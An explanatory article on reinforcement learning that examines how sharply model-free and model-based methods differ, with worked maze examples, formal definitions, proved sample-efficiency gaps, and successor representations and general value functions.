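# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning: how sharp the divide is, and what training on many goals does to it

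## Reinforcement learning, goals and the textbook distinction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and Atari games and controllers for robot arms. Its methods usually fall into two families. Model-based methods learn, or are given, a description of how the environment responds to actions, and use it to work out what to do. Model-free methods skip the description and learn from experience only what to do, or how good each option is. The line between the families may be less sharp than the names suggest, especially for agents that learn to pursue many goals in one environment, because an agent that can get from any place to any other seems to know something close to the layout.

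### States, rewards and values

A small maze can illustrate the basic terms. It has six squares in two rows, with A, B and C above D, E and F. A wall separates B from E, so the squares form a ring with A and F on opposite sides. Each square is a state, a full description of the agent's situation. In every state the agent has four actions (up, down, left and right), and moving into a wall leaves it where it was. The transition function P(s′ | s, a), also called the environment's dynamics, gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In this maze every probability is 0 or 1. For example, "right" in B always leads to C. On a slippery floor, the same action might lead to C with probability 0.8 and leave the agent in B with probability 0.2.

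Reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. Suppose it is 1 for entering F, which ends the trip, and 0 for everything else. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9, so early reward is worth more than late reward. A route from A that enters F on its third step is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Q-value is the expected discounted reward from taking a given action in a given state and then following a policy. Under the best policy, "down" in C has a Q-value of 1, "right" in B has 0.9 and "right" in A has 0.81. "Down" in A also has 0.81, because the route through D and E is just as short.

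The Q-values of neighbouring states hang together, and the Bellman equation expresses how. For the best policy it reads:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′, and the maximum over all actions a′ available there. The left side is the value of an action. The right side is an average, over the states the action may lead to, of the reward on the way plus the discounted value of the best action from there. For "right" in B, the equation gives 0.9 = 0 + 0.9 × 1. The equation for any other policy replaces the maximum with an average over the actions that policy takes. The transition function appears on the right side, so correct Q-values depend on the dynamics even when a learning method never represents the dynamics.

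### Q-learning and Dyna

An agent that knew the transition function and the rewards could solve the Bellman equation by calculation. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, needs neither. It lets the environment supply the next state and then corrects one entry in a table of Q-values:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. In this example, α = 0.5 and every entry in the table starts at zero. On its first trip the agent wanders until it steps down from C into F and collects its reward. The entry for "down" in C rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. All other entries stay at zero, because no earlier step brought a reward or led to a square with a positive entry. If the second trip runs through A, B and C, the step from B to C raises the entry for "right" in B to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. The entry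 for "right" in A stays at zero until a third trip. Positive values spread back from the goal by one square per trip, and after each update the agent discards the experience that produced it. The table contains one number for each square and action, but no prediction of where an action leads.

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, a class of systems that dates from 1990 and adds such predictions. In the version called Dyna-Q, the agent acts and updates its Q-values exactly as above, so "down" in C again stands at 0.5 after the first trip. It also records what followed each action in a second table, the model: "right" in A led to B with reward 0, "right" in B led to C with reward 0, and "down" in C led to F with reward 1. The agent then uses the model to generate imagined experience. It picks a square and an action,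 say B and "right", looks up the outcome, which is C with reward 0, and applies the same update formula. The entry for "right" in B rises to 0.225 although the agent has not moved. An imagined step from A to B then raises the entry for "right" in A to about 0.1. The agent picks at random, so the right steps may take a while to come up, but one real trip can now be enough to raise all three entries, which took three trips without the model.

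Sutton tested the idea in a maze of six by nine squares, using a related system, Dyna-AHC, that stores its policy separately from its estimates of how good each state is. The system took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for every real one. It learned in all three cases, and learned faster with more imagined steps. With 100, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the system had learned only the last move before the goal when it took no imagined steps, but had worked out moves for much of the maze when it took 100.

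Dyna, unlike Q-learning, has a model, a component that returns a next state for an action the agent is not taking. A Dyna-Q agent still chooses actions as a Q-learner does, by picking the one with the highest Q-value in its current square. It uses the model in the background to update those Q-values. Other model-based methods use the model when choosing an action, as a chess program does when it searches through possible continuations. Planning in this sense means choosing actions by working out their predicted consequences.

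### The textbook line and its trade-offs

Textbooks distinguish model-free from model-based learning by whether the agent builds an explicit model. According to the textbook chapter *Model-Free Methods*, model-free learning does not require "building explicit representations of the transition and reward models." *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in model-based reinforcement learning, the term "world model" often means a learned transition function together with a predictor of rewards. Elsewhere the term is used much more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls it "surprisingly ambiguous" and observes that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. Whether model-free agents have world models is a substantive question only if a world model means an approximation of the transition function, because under the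 loosest definition every competent agent has one. Even the word "explicit" is hard to define formally.

The usual argument for model-based methods is that a model lets the agent learn more from limited experience, as the Dyna maze shows, and can be reused when the rewards change. Model-free methods are favoured because they are simpler and don't require modelling an environment with many variables, which may be harder than acting well in it. Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018) write in *Temporal Difference Models* that model-free learning often needs impractically large amounts of experience, while model-based learning often levels off at a lower performance because errors in the model distort the agent's choices.

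These are tendencies, and Sutton's results include an exception. In one experiment, he blocked the short path through a maze after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two versions of Dyna-Q found the new route after about 800 more steps. Dyna-AHC, which also had a model and took just as many imagined steps, earned almost no reward after the change.

### Learning for many goals

So far the agent has had one goal, F, and its Q-values are useless for reaching D. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, took up the case in which the goal keeps changing, as it would for a delivery robot that receives a new destination every few minutes. The solution, DG learning, makes the goal an extra input. DG(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent begins with action a and then continues in the best way. It is 0 when s and g are the same state. Otherwise it obeys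 a relative of the Bellman equation:

DG(s, a, g) = 1 + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min DG(s′, a′, g)

In the maze, DG(B, right, F) is 2 and DG(B, left, F) is 4. The agent learns these numbers from experience with an update of the same form as Q-learning's, and it picks the action with the smallest number for its current square and goal. An agent like this, whose policy or values take a goal as an input, is called goal-conditioned.

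Such an agent can learn about many goals from one step. When it moves right from B to C on its way to F, it can also correct its estimates of how far that move takes it towards A, C, D and E. Kaelbling reports in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* that, with this "all-goals updating", DG learning coped with changing goals using about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning required. However, the table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. With six squares and four actions, that makes 144 entries, compared with 24 in a Q-table, and the number grows with the square of the number of states.

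In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues replaced the table with a single learned function V(s, g) that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. This function can exploit similarities between goals as well as between states. They showed that it can give useful values for goals not seen in training, which a table cannot do.

Learning is still difficult when success is rare, because an agent that never reaches its goal sees the same reward at every step and has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, compare this to a hockey player who shoots wide of the net. The shot failed, but it would have scored if the net had been further to the right. In their method, hindsight relabelling, the agent stores its experience twice after each attempt, once with the original goal and once with a state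 it actually reached as the goal. If the agent set out from A for F and got no further than D, it records a failure at reaching F and a success at reaching D. Both records are valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the environment responds to them. The method requires an off-policy learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, which can learn about one way of acting from experience gathered under another.

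Relabelling can improve performance substantially. In one test by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the state was a row of bits, each action flipped one bit, and the agent had to match a target row. A neural-network version of Q-learning solved the task only for rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling, but for rows of up to 50 bits with it.

Relabelling also changes what information goes into the values. Pong and colleagues criticise classic model-free learning for using only the reward as a signal and ignoring the information in the transitions themselves. Once any state can serve as the goal, the fact that "down" in A led to D is itself a training signal. The algorithm still has no separate part that predicts next states, so it is still model-free by the textbook criterion.

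"Many goals" can mean several things, and the differences matter for what an agent might learn about its environment. The simplest goal is a target state, such as being at D. Andrychowicz and colleagues allow a slightly wider class, in which a goal is any condition that is true or false of a state, such as being in the top row. An arbitrary reward function is more general still. It may give a reward of 1 for each visit to B and −3 for each visit to D, indefinitely, which no target state can express. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn about many reward functions at once.

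In all of these cases the maze stays the same. A maze and a card game are unrelated tasks with no transition function in common. *Universal Successor Representations* (2018) rules out any transfer between completely unrelated tasks, so it considers only tasks with the same dynamics and different goals. Zhu's notation indexes the transition function P by environment and the reward by task. Each further goal in the same maze adds another set of Bellman equations containing the same P. A long list of unrelated tasks need not reveal much about any one environment, because each task has its own P.

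### Three separate questions

A learning algorithm is normally called "model-free" if it has no explicit component that predicts the consequences of actions and helps choose or improve them. By this definition, Q-learning, DG learning and hindsight relabelling are model-free, but Dyna is not. Reading the code is enough to classify an algorithm, even before training begins.

How much the trained agent's values or policy determine about the environment is a separate question. An observer who knows the rewards and the discount factor, but not the layout, cannot tell from correct Q-values for the single goal F where "right" in B leads. The action has the value 0.9, so the next square must be worth 1, but C and E are both worth 1. The action could lead to C, to E, or to either one at random. Correct DG values for every goal resolve the ambiguity. DG(B, right, C) equals 1, which is possible only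 if "right" in B always leads to C, since any other outcome would take at least one more step. The observer can therefore read the transition off the table. A recoverable model is a world model that an outside procedure can compute from an agent's values or policy. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 concern how much can be inferred in this way when the agent is imperfect or the observer sees only its behaviour.

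A world model may be recoverable from an agent that doesn't use one when it acts. An agent with a perfect DG table may just look up the smallest entry for its current square and goal, in which case only the observer makes the inference about B and C. A used model is a world model inside the agent whose predictions causally affect its choices. Finding one requires evidence about the agent's internal workings or about how it behaves when something changes.

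The answers can differ within a single system. In the temporal difference models of Pong and colleagues, an agent learns goal-conditioned values by model-free methods and then uses them for model-based control. Similarly, in the maze, a program could search a finished DG table for a chain of squares from A to F in which each square is one step from the last. It would find A, B, C, F, and it would be planning, using a table learned by model-free methods as its model. Dyna-Q, conversely, learns with a model but acts from its Q-values alone once learning stops.

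## Formal definitions of "model-free" and the cases that strain them

One can classify Q-learning and Dyna by reading the code, because nobody disputes which part of Dyna is the model. Other programs are harder to classify, and researchers who wanted to prove theorems about all model-free algorithms needed a stricter rule. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li and colleagues, 2006) found it "difficult to articulate a hard and fast rule" and settled on a definition based on memory use. *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2023) noted that the field still had no agreed general definition. The proposed definitions classify some familiar algorithms in opposite ways, so interpreting a theorem about "model-free" learning requires knowing which definition it uses.

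### Four places to draw the line

A model-free algorithm, in the everyday sense, has no explicit part that predicts next states and is used to choose or improve actions. This definition covers Q-learning, DG learning and policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that turned out well. It doesn't specify what counts as a part or a state. MuZero, for instance, searches ahead with a learned model, but trains that model to predict rewards, values and its own choices of action rather than what the environment will look like.

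Strehl and colleagues instead define a learning algorithm as model-free if its memory use is always o(S²A), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. A full transition table holds one probability for every combination of state, action and next state, or S²A numbers in total. A model-free algorithm's memory must grow more slowly than this table as the environment gets larger. The definition limits only how much the algorithm stores, so a Q-table qualifies because it has S × A entries.

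Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, restrict what an algorithm can see. Their definition starts from a set G of functions that assign a number to each state and action, such as candidate Q-functions or candidate policies. The profile of a state x is the list of all these numbers:

Φ_G(x) = [ g(x, a) ] for every g in G and every action a

Let G be a set of candidate functions, and let Φ_G(x) be the list of values g(x, a) for every function g in G and every action a, given an observation x. An algorithm is model-free using G if it accesses x only through Φ_G(x) during its entire run. Q-learning, policy-gradient methods and many others can work from these values alone.

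Pinon and colleagues describe a broader class that also includes some planners. An algorithm in this class interacts with the environment only through an interface, which returns the reward, a pointer to the next state and the outputs of certain learned functions at that state after each action. The pointer is a bare label that lets the algorithm return to the state and try a different action. The algorithm receives a state's full description only when the agent acts from that state, so it never receives descriptions of the states in which attempts end. The learned functions must also treat all coordinates of a state alike, so shuffling the coordinates of every state in the same way leaves the outputs unchanged. Pinon and colleagues consider this requirement natural for a learner with no prior knowledge of the task, and prove that neural networks trained from random starting weights satisfy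 it on average.

Pointers allow trial steps from any state already visited, so an algorithm can search through possible continuations and still belong to the class. The journal version, *A Limitation on Black-Box Dynamics Approaches to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists AlphaZero as a member. AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go by searching ahead with the known rules. It runs the rules forward without inspecting them, and in that respect it treats the dynamics as a black box.

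### Delayed Q-learning

Strehl and colleagues used the memory definition to address an open question, whether an agent could learn to act well from less experience than it would need to estimate the dynamics. Every algorithm then known to learn efficiently in all finite environments built a model.

Their answer was an algorithm called delayed Q-learning. It starts every Q-value at the highest value possible, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. It reconsiders a Q-value only after trying that action m times in that state, when it averages the m observed values of r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). If the average is below the current Q-value by at least 2ε₁, where ε₁ is a small constant, the Q-value drops to the average plus ε₁. In the maze, each early attempt at "right" in A yields 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so after m attempts the Q-value falls from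 10 to 9 + ε₁. Actions that the agent has rarely tried keep their high Q-values, so the agent explores by choosing them. If an update fails and no other Q-value has changed in the meantime, the agent stops collecting data for that Q-value until another one changes.

The algorithm stores a few numbers for each state and action, far fewer than S²A in total. Strehl and colleagues proved that the number of steps on which it acts noticeably worse than the best policy grows in proportion to S × A, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee, for a model-based algorithm called R-max, grew in proportion to S² × A. However, the new guarantee has an extra factor of 1/(ε(1 − γ)), where ε is the tolerated shortfall in value. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 this factor is 100, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new guarantee is better only for environments with more than 100 states.

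Both figures are upper bounds, so they compare guarantees rather than actual learning speeds. Even so, the proof shows that an agent can learn near-optimal behaviour for one reward function without enough experience to determine the whole transition function. It doesn't show that using a model is a disadvantage. Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020) combined delayed Q-learning with a Dyna-style model in *A Hybrid PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and reported that the hybrid outperforms both parent algorithms in most cases.

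### Hard cases

In deterministic mazes like the one above, but of any size, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Algorithm | No next-state predictor | Memory below S²A | Access through profiles | Restricted interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | model-free | model-free | model-free | inside |
| Q-learning that stores all past transitions | disputed | not model-free | model-free | inside |
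| Dyna-Q | not model-free | model-free | model-free | inside |
| DG learning with every square as a goal | model-free | not model-free | model-free | outside |

Under the memory definition, Dyna-Q counts as model-free and DG learning does not, which is the reverse of how they are usually classified. Dyna-Q's model of a deterministic maze stores one next square and one reward for each square and action. In the six-square maze that is 24 rows, in addition to 24 Q-values, and the total grows only with S × A. The DG table has 144 entries, as many as a full transition table would need. In a large maze, a DG learner would count as model-free if it had a fixed list of ten goals, but not if any square could be a goal. The successor representation, a table of expected future visits from each state to each other state, raises a similar difficulty.

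In fairness to Strehl and colleagues, their theorem concerns environments in general, and on a slippery floor a full model does need a probability for every possible next square. But as Sun and colleagues point out, the definition also fails to separate model-free from model-based methods when a neural network replaces the table. Any network that plays Go is vastly smaller than a transition table for Go, so the definition would class it as model-free whatever the network computes.

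The profile definition has the opposite weakness. As Sun and colleagues note, it counts every algorithm as model-free in the tabular case. If G contains every possible Q-function, then for each square it contains a function that equals 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The function that equals 1 identifies the agent's current square, so the agent can do anything it could have done by seeing the square directly. The restriction matters only when there are too many states to list and G is limited.

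### Replay buffers

The disputed entry in the table concerns experience replay, in which an agent stores its past transitions in a buffer and learns from them again later. Most neural-network versions of Q-learning do this, as does hindsight relabelling, and researchers routinely call them model-free. But suppose the agent in the maze keeps the latest transition for each square and action, and repeatedly picks one at random to update its Q-values. One of its records is "B, right, reward 0, C". Replaying it produces the same update as Dyna-Q's imagined step from B to C, because Dyna-Q's model has the same record. In this setting the two algorithms do the same calculations, but the stored transitions are called a buffer in one and a model in the other.

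Van Seijen and Sutton (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, observe that the replay buffer can be seen either as a model or as a way to avoid having one. They also prove that a model-based method for evaluating a policy and a model-free method with replay can produce exactly the same sequence of value functions. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, say that replay can be used for planning, in the broad sense of using more computation, but no more data, to improve predictions and behaviour.

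A buffer and a learned model do differ when the agent needs a prediction for a move it has not recorded. If it has never tried "left" in E, the buffer has no entry for that move, whereas a neural network trained to predict next states would return a guess. The guess might be right, because the network has seen "left" work the same way elsewhere, or it might be wrong and corrupt the Q-values. Pan, Zaheer and colleagues, in *Organizing Experience*, stress the flexibility that a model offers over replay, while van Hasselt and colleagues stress the risk. The latter hypothesise that replay should do at least as well as a learned model when the model only supplies imagined transitions from states already seen to an otherwise model-free update. They see more promise in using the model to plan forward and decide what to do now. This suggests that how an agent uses its transition data matters at least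 as much as whether the data are stored in a buffer or in a network.

### Linear values and linear models

Replay at least keeps the transitions. In one important case a learner that discards them ends up with the same values as a planner, a result that Parr and colleagues proved in 2008. The case is linear estimation of the values of a fixed policy. Each state has a list of features φ(s), such as position and speed, and the estimated value is a weighted sum w·φ(s). Temporal-difference learning corrects the weights w after each step much as Q-learning corrects a table entry. It settles where the corrections cancel out over the data:

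Σ φ(s) · [ r + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s) ] = 0

A planner can instead use the same data to fit a linear model by least squares. The model consists of a matrix F that predicts the next features from the current ones, and weights q that predict the reward. The planner then solves the model's Bellman equation, w = q + γFw, for w.

The solutions coincide because least-squares prediction errors are uncorrelated with the features. In the sum above, φ(s) multiplies both r and φ(s′), so replacing the actual reward and next features with the model's predictions introduces errors that add up to zero. This gives the planner's equation, so the same w solves both equations, provided no feature is redundant.

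A single feature makes this easy to check. Suppose the data consist of two transitions. The first leads from a state whose feature is 1 to a state whose feature is 2, with reward 0. The second leads from that state to one whose feature is 0, with reward 1. The best linear model has F = 0.4 and q = 0.4, and planning with γ = 0.9 gives w = 0.4 / (1 − 0.36) = 0.625. The temporal-difference corrections cancel out when 2 − 3.2w = 0, which also gives w = 0.625. The model is poor, since it predicts 0.4 after feature 1 when the next feature is actually 2. Temporal-difference learning never makes that prediction, but it arrives at the same values, with the same errors.

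The equivalence requires the same features, the same data and a fixed policy, and it covers only the values. If the rewards changed, the planner could combine F with new reward weights, while the value learner, which has only w, would have to start again.

### Gaps in linear control and in tables

There is a general reason to expect model-based and model-free methods to learn different amounts from the same data, so the distinction between them is probably substantive. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization* (2022) compares the value functions that remain possible after each kind of learner has seen the same data, and finds that the model-based learner's set is never larger and is generally smaller.

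Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, measured the difference in a standard problem of control theory. The state x is a list of n numbers, the control u is a list of d numbers, and the system moves according to

next x = A x + B u + random noise

The cost at each step is quadratic in x and u, and the learner doesn't know the matrices A and B. To evaluate a fixed controller, the model-based method estimates the dynamics by least squares and calculates the values from the estimate. The model-free method, least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), solves for the values directly. After T steps on a certain family of systems with n state variables, the squared error is at most of order n²/T for the model-based method and at least of order n³/T for LSTD. With ten state variables, LSTD needs on the order of ten times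 as much data to reach the same error.

The results were similar for finding a good controller. After N trial runs, the model-based method's excess cost was at most of order nd/N, while policy gradient's was at least of order d²n/N. This held even when Tu and Recht gave policy gradient the exact advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice and greatly reduces the noise in learning. When they gave it less help, the gap widened by further factors of n and of the length of each run. They also proved that no method can beat the model-based rates by more than a constant factor on these families.

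LSTD is a linear value learner, so the equivalence from the previous section applies to it. Its features in this problem are the products of pairs of state variables, so it returns the same values as a planner whose linear model predicts the next value of every product. The model-based method that outperforms it predicts the next value of each variable and derives the products from those, which leaves far fewer quantities to estimate. On this reading, the gap in policy evaluation comes from how efficiently the dynamics are modeled, even though only one of the two algorithms contains an explicit model. Memory use does not separate the methods either. Tu and Recht put storage at order n(n + d) for the dynamics and (n + d)² for the Q-function, so the Q-function is slightly larger here.

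For finite environments, they summarised the best results known at the time in terms of regret, the total reward lost while learning. With H steps per attempt and T steps in all, the best model-based guarantee was of order √(H²SAT), and the best model-free one was of order √(H³SAT). *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* later closed this gap with a model-free method that, given enough data, matches the √(H²SAT) lower bound for all algorithms, up to logarithmic factors. Proving that a class of algorithms is inherently worse takes a lower bound on the regret of the whole class, not just a gap between the best known guarantees.

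### Exponential gaps

Sun and colleagues proved such a bound with a family of problems that work like a combination lock with d switches. The agent sets the switches one at a time, each to −1 or +1, and the state records the settings so far. At the last step, each switch that matches a hidden combination keeps its value in the state, and each one that doesn't changes to 2. The reward is 1 if the state then contains no 2, and 0 otherwise.

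An agent that can read the final state needs only one failed attempt, because the 2s mark exactly the switches to flip. A general model-based algorithm, which starts with a class of possible models and eliminates those whose predictions don't fit its observations, also solves the problem in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with d. A model-free learner, as Sun and colleagues define it, sees only profiles. Sun and colleagues let G consist of the optimal Q-functions and policies for all 2^d possible combinations. These functions all agree about final states, because the reward depends only on whether a 2 is present. The dials therefore all read 1 after success and 0 after failure, regardless of which switches were wrong. The learner can do no better than try combinations, and with 20 switches there are over a million.

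The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the model-based algorithm needs a class of models that contains the true one, while the model-free learner needs only a class of value functions that contains the right one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption can be much stronger. Pinon and colleagues add that the algorithm must know the set of possible problems in advance, which is usually not a safe assumption in practice.

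They therefore looked for a gap that a general-purpose method could exploit. Their problems have a horizon of H steps and a hidden word b of H − 2 binary digits. The first step leads at random to one of two sides, whatever the agent does:

- On the left-hand side the agent has no control. With probability 1/3 it ends in a rewarding state, and otherwise in a state with no reward.
- On the right-hand side the state records the agent's H − 2 binary actions. The last step erases the record and replaces each action with a pair of digits, (1, 0) if the action matched b and (0, 1) if it did not. The reward is 1 if every action matched, and the state is then the same rewarding state as on the left.

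With H = 4 and b = 01, for example, the actions 0 and 0 lead to the final pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which show that only the second action was wrong. An algorithm behind the restricted interface cannot use this information. Every failed attempt ends in a state with exactly one 1 in each pair, and those coordinates were 0 in all the states from which the agent has acted. Shuffling coordinates can therefore turn any of these final states into any other without altering the stored data, so a function that treats coordinates alike must give them all the same output. On the right-hand side, the algorithm can only guess among 2^(H−2) options. Tree search doesn't help, since it only makes the guesses faster. By the theorem, any algorithm in the class that makes fewer than on the order of 2^H calls to the interface fails with probability at least 1/3 on some problem in the family.

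A simple goal-conditioned method succeeds with data and computation polynomial in H. It acts at random for a while and adopts the most rewarding final state as its goal. On the left, this state is easy to find. From the same data, the method learns to predict which action the agent took, given the current state and the state in which the attempt ended. On the right, this means learning which action puts (1, 0) in each pair, and failed attempts are as useful for this as successful ones. The agent then uses the predictor to choose actions that lead to the goal. The method never predicts a next state, so it is model-free in the everyday sense.

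Pinon and colleagues also ran the comparison with neural networks. The goal-conditioned method received 1,000 random attempts, while two standard model-free methods, fitted Q-iteration and proximal policy optimization (PPO), each received 50 rounds of 1,000 attempts. They did ten runs at each horizon, up to about 50. The standard methods soon failed as the horizon grew, but the goal-conditioned method kept succeeding at much longer horizons.

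Tuning may partly explain exactly where each method fails, because the experimenters optimised the settings at horizon 45 for the goal-conditioned method, 17 for PPO and 12 for fitted Q-iteration. It could hardly explain the whole difference, though. At horizon 17 the right-hand side has 32,768 possible action sequences, roughly as many as blind guessing could cover with the about 25,000 attempts that end up there, but at horizon 45 it has almost nine trillion.

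### How sharp a proved gap makes the divide

These lower bounds hold for every algorithm in the class, including ones not yet invented, but the classes don't match the textbook division into model-free and model-based. Pinon and colleagues put Q-learning and AlphaZero in one class, and goal-conditioned values, inverse models and planners that look inside their model in the other. In both exponential constructions, the final state contains a full record of the learner's mistakes, but the losing algorithms cannot read it. The proofs therefore separate learners by how they use information about the states they reach, and an explicit next-state predictor is only one way to use it.

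Goal-conditioned learning does not solve the problem in general either. *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2025) constructs logic puzzles in which an agent fixes true-or-false variables one by one and earns a reward if all conditions hold. It joins K independent puzzles into one and puts the critical first choice of each at the start. A failed attempt doesn't reveal which of the K choices was wrong. If the learner's initial beliefs favour the right choice no more than the wrong one, an idealised algorithm based on the Bellman equation needs at least 2^(K−1) attempts on average, or more than half a million for 20 puzzles. The same limitation applies to hindsight relabelling with values for getting from any state to any other. Each action just fills in the next variable, so the dynamics are known from the start and a better world model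 would not help. A classical logic solver avoids the problem by exploiting the puzzle's structure.

The proofs also don't show which kind of method will do better on ordinary tasks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2025) reports that Dyna-style algorithms perform well in OpenAI Gym but can do much worse in the DeepMind Control Suite, although these two popular collections of simulated control tasks are similar and use the same physics engine.

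Sun and colleagues themselves show most clearly that their gap depends on the definition. In an appendix, they enlarge G for the lock by adding three reward functions per switch, which pay 1 if the switch's final value is not −1, not +1 or not 2, respectively. At the final state the Q-values equal these rewards, and exactly one of the three is zero for each switch, so the Q-values reveal every switch's final value. The learner still sees only values and still counts as model-free, but the number of attempts it needs falls from exponential in d to a constant.

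## Learned predictions that lie between a value and a model

Q-values depend on one reward function and one policy, while a transition function depends on neither. Several kinds of learned prediction lie between the two, and an agent can learn most of them with updates much like Q-learning's. The predictions differ in how much information about the dynamics they contain and in how much they depend on what the agent will do after its next action.

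### The successor representation

The successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, predicts where the agent will spend its time. For a fixed policy, let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ in one step. The matrix power Pⁿ then holds the probabilities for n steps. The successor representation M adds them all up, discounted by delay:

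M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

The identity matrix I counts the starting state. The second equality holds because everything after the first term is γP times the whole sum, so M = I + γPM, which rearranges to (I − γP)M = I.

Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) explain in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* that each column of M is a value function. M(s, g) is the value of state s when the reward is 1 in state g and 0 everywhere else. For any other reward function, written as a list R with one entry per state, the values are V = MR. M therefore gives the values of one policy under every reward function that depends only on the state.

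The agent can learn M without estimating P. After a step from s to s′, it corrects the whole row for s, with one update for each target state g:

new M(s, g) = old M(s, g) + α · [ 1(s = g) + γ M(s′, g) − old M(s, g) ]

The term 1(s = g) is 1 if s is the target and 0 otherwise. Every step changes the table, even if the agent never finds a reward. Blier and colleagues show that, with a table and deterministic rewards, learning M and multiplying by R gives the same values as learning the values directly, so learning M is no faster for a single reward. It helps when the rewards change, because the agent then needs only a new R.

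A two-state example shows how much M contains. An agent moves between a kitchen and a hall. Under its policy, it stays in the kitchen with probability 0.9 and in the hall with probability 0.8, so P = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]], with the kitchen first. For γ = 0.5:

I − γP = [[0.55, −0.05], [−0.1, 0.6]]

M ≈ [[1.846, 0.154], [0.308, 1.692]]

Each row of M adds up to 2, the total discounted time 1/(1 − γ). Solving the definition for P gives P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. Here M⁻¹ is the matrix I − γP above. Subtracting it from I leaves [[0.45, 0.05], [0.1, 0.4]], and dividing by γ = 0.5 returns the original P. Small errors in M change the recovered P only slightly in this case. Rounding M to one decimal place gives [[0.87, 0.13], [0.2, 0.8]] for P.

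What the observer recovers, however, is an average over the policy's actions:

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s. Suppose the agent has two actions, "stay" and "move", that always work, and it chooses "move" 10% of the time in the kitchen and 20% of the time in the hall. Now suppose instead that neither action has any influence, and the agent drifts between the rooms with the same probabilities whatever it does. P and M are identical in the two cases, so M does not reveal whether the agent has any control over where it goes.

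Making the first action an input removes the ambiguity. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a matrix M_a for an agent that takes action a once and then follows the policy. It satisfies M_a = I + γP_aM, where P_a holds the transitions for action a alone. Solving for P_a gives P_a = (M_a − I)M⁻¹/γ. For "move", the kitchen row of M_a is about (1.154, 0.846) if the actions work and (1.846, 0.154) if they don't. So exact predictions about a single policy can determine the effect of every action, including actions the policy never chooses, as long as they cover each action as a first step.

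### General value functions and successor features

In a large environment, learning a prediction for every pair of states is impractical, and most of the predictions would be useless. An agent can instead learn the answers to selected questions, which *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) expresses as general value functions. Specifying one of these functions requires a policy, a reward for each state, a probability of stopping in each state, and a final reward for the state where the prediction stops. None of these has to match the agent's actual task. In a game, for example, a reward of 1 per move makes the value a prediction of how many moves are left.

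This format covers the whole range from values to models. If a question always stops after one step, and its only reward is a final reward of 1 for arriving in s′, its answer is P(s′ | s, a). The answers to a full set of such questions form a transition table. The answers to questions that run longer depend on the policy those questions specify.

Horde is an architecture for learning many of these functions at once, which Sutton and colleagues tested on a mobile robot. Each function has its own learner, called a "demon". A prediction demon evaluates a given policy, while a control demon learns a policy that maximises its own reward. The robot can behave in only one way at a time, so the demons learn off-policy. For example, a demon that predicts what would happen if the robot followed a wall can learn whenever the robot happens to do so. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) report in *Scaling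 Life-long Off-policy Learning* that a robot had already learned thousands of general value functions accurately in real time, but for only one policy at a time. Each demon learns only the prediction or policy it was set up to learn, so a goal that no existing demon covers requires a new demon and more learning.

Successor features reduce this need by grouping questions that share a policy and a discount factor. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced them as a generalisation of Dayan's idea. The designer, or another learning method, supplies a list of features φ that describes each step. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of these features after action a in state s. The agent learns them like ordinary values, with φ in place of the reward. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ · w, its Q-values are ψ(s, a)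 · w.

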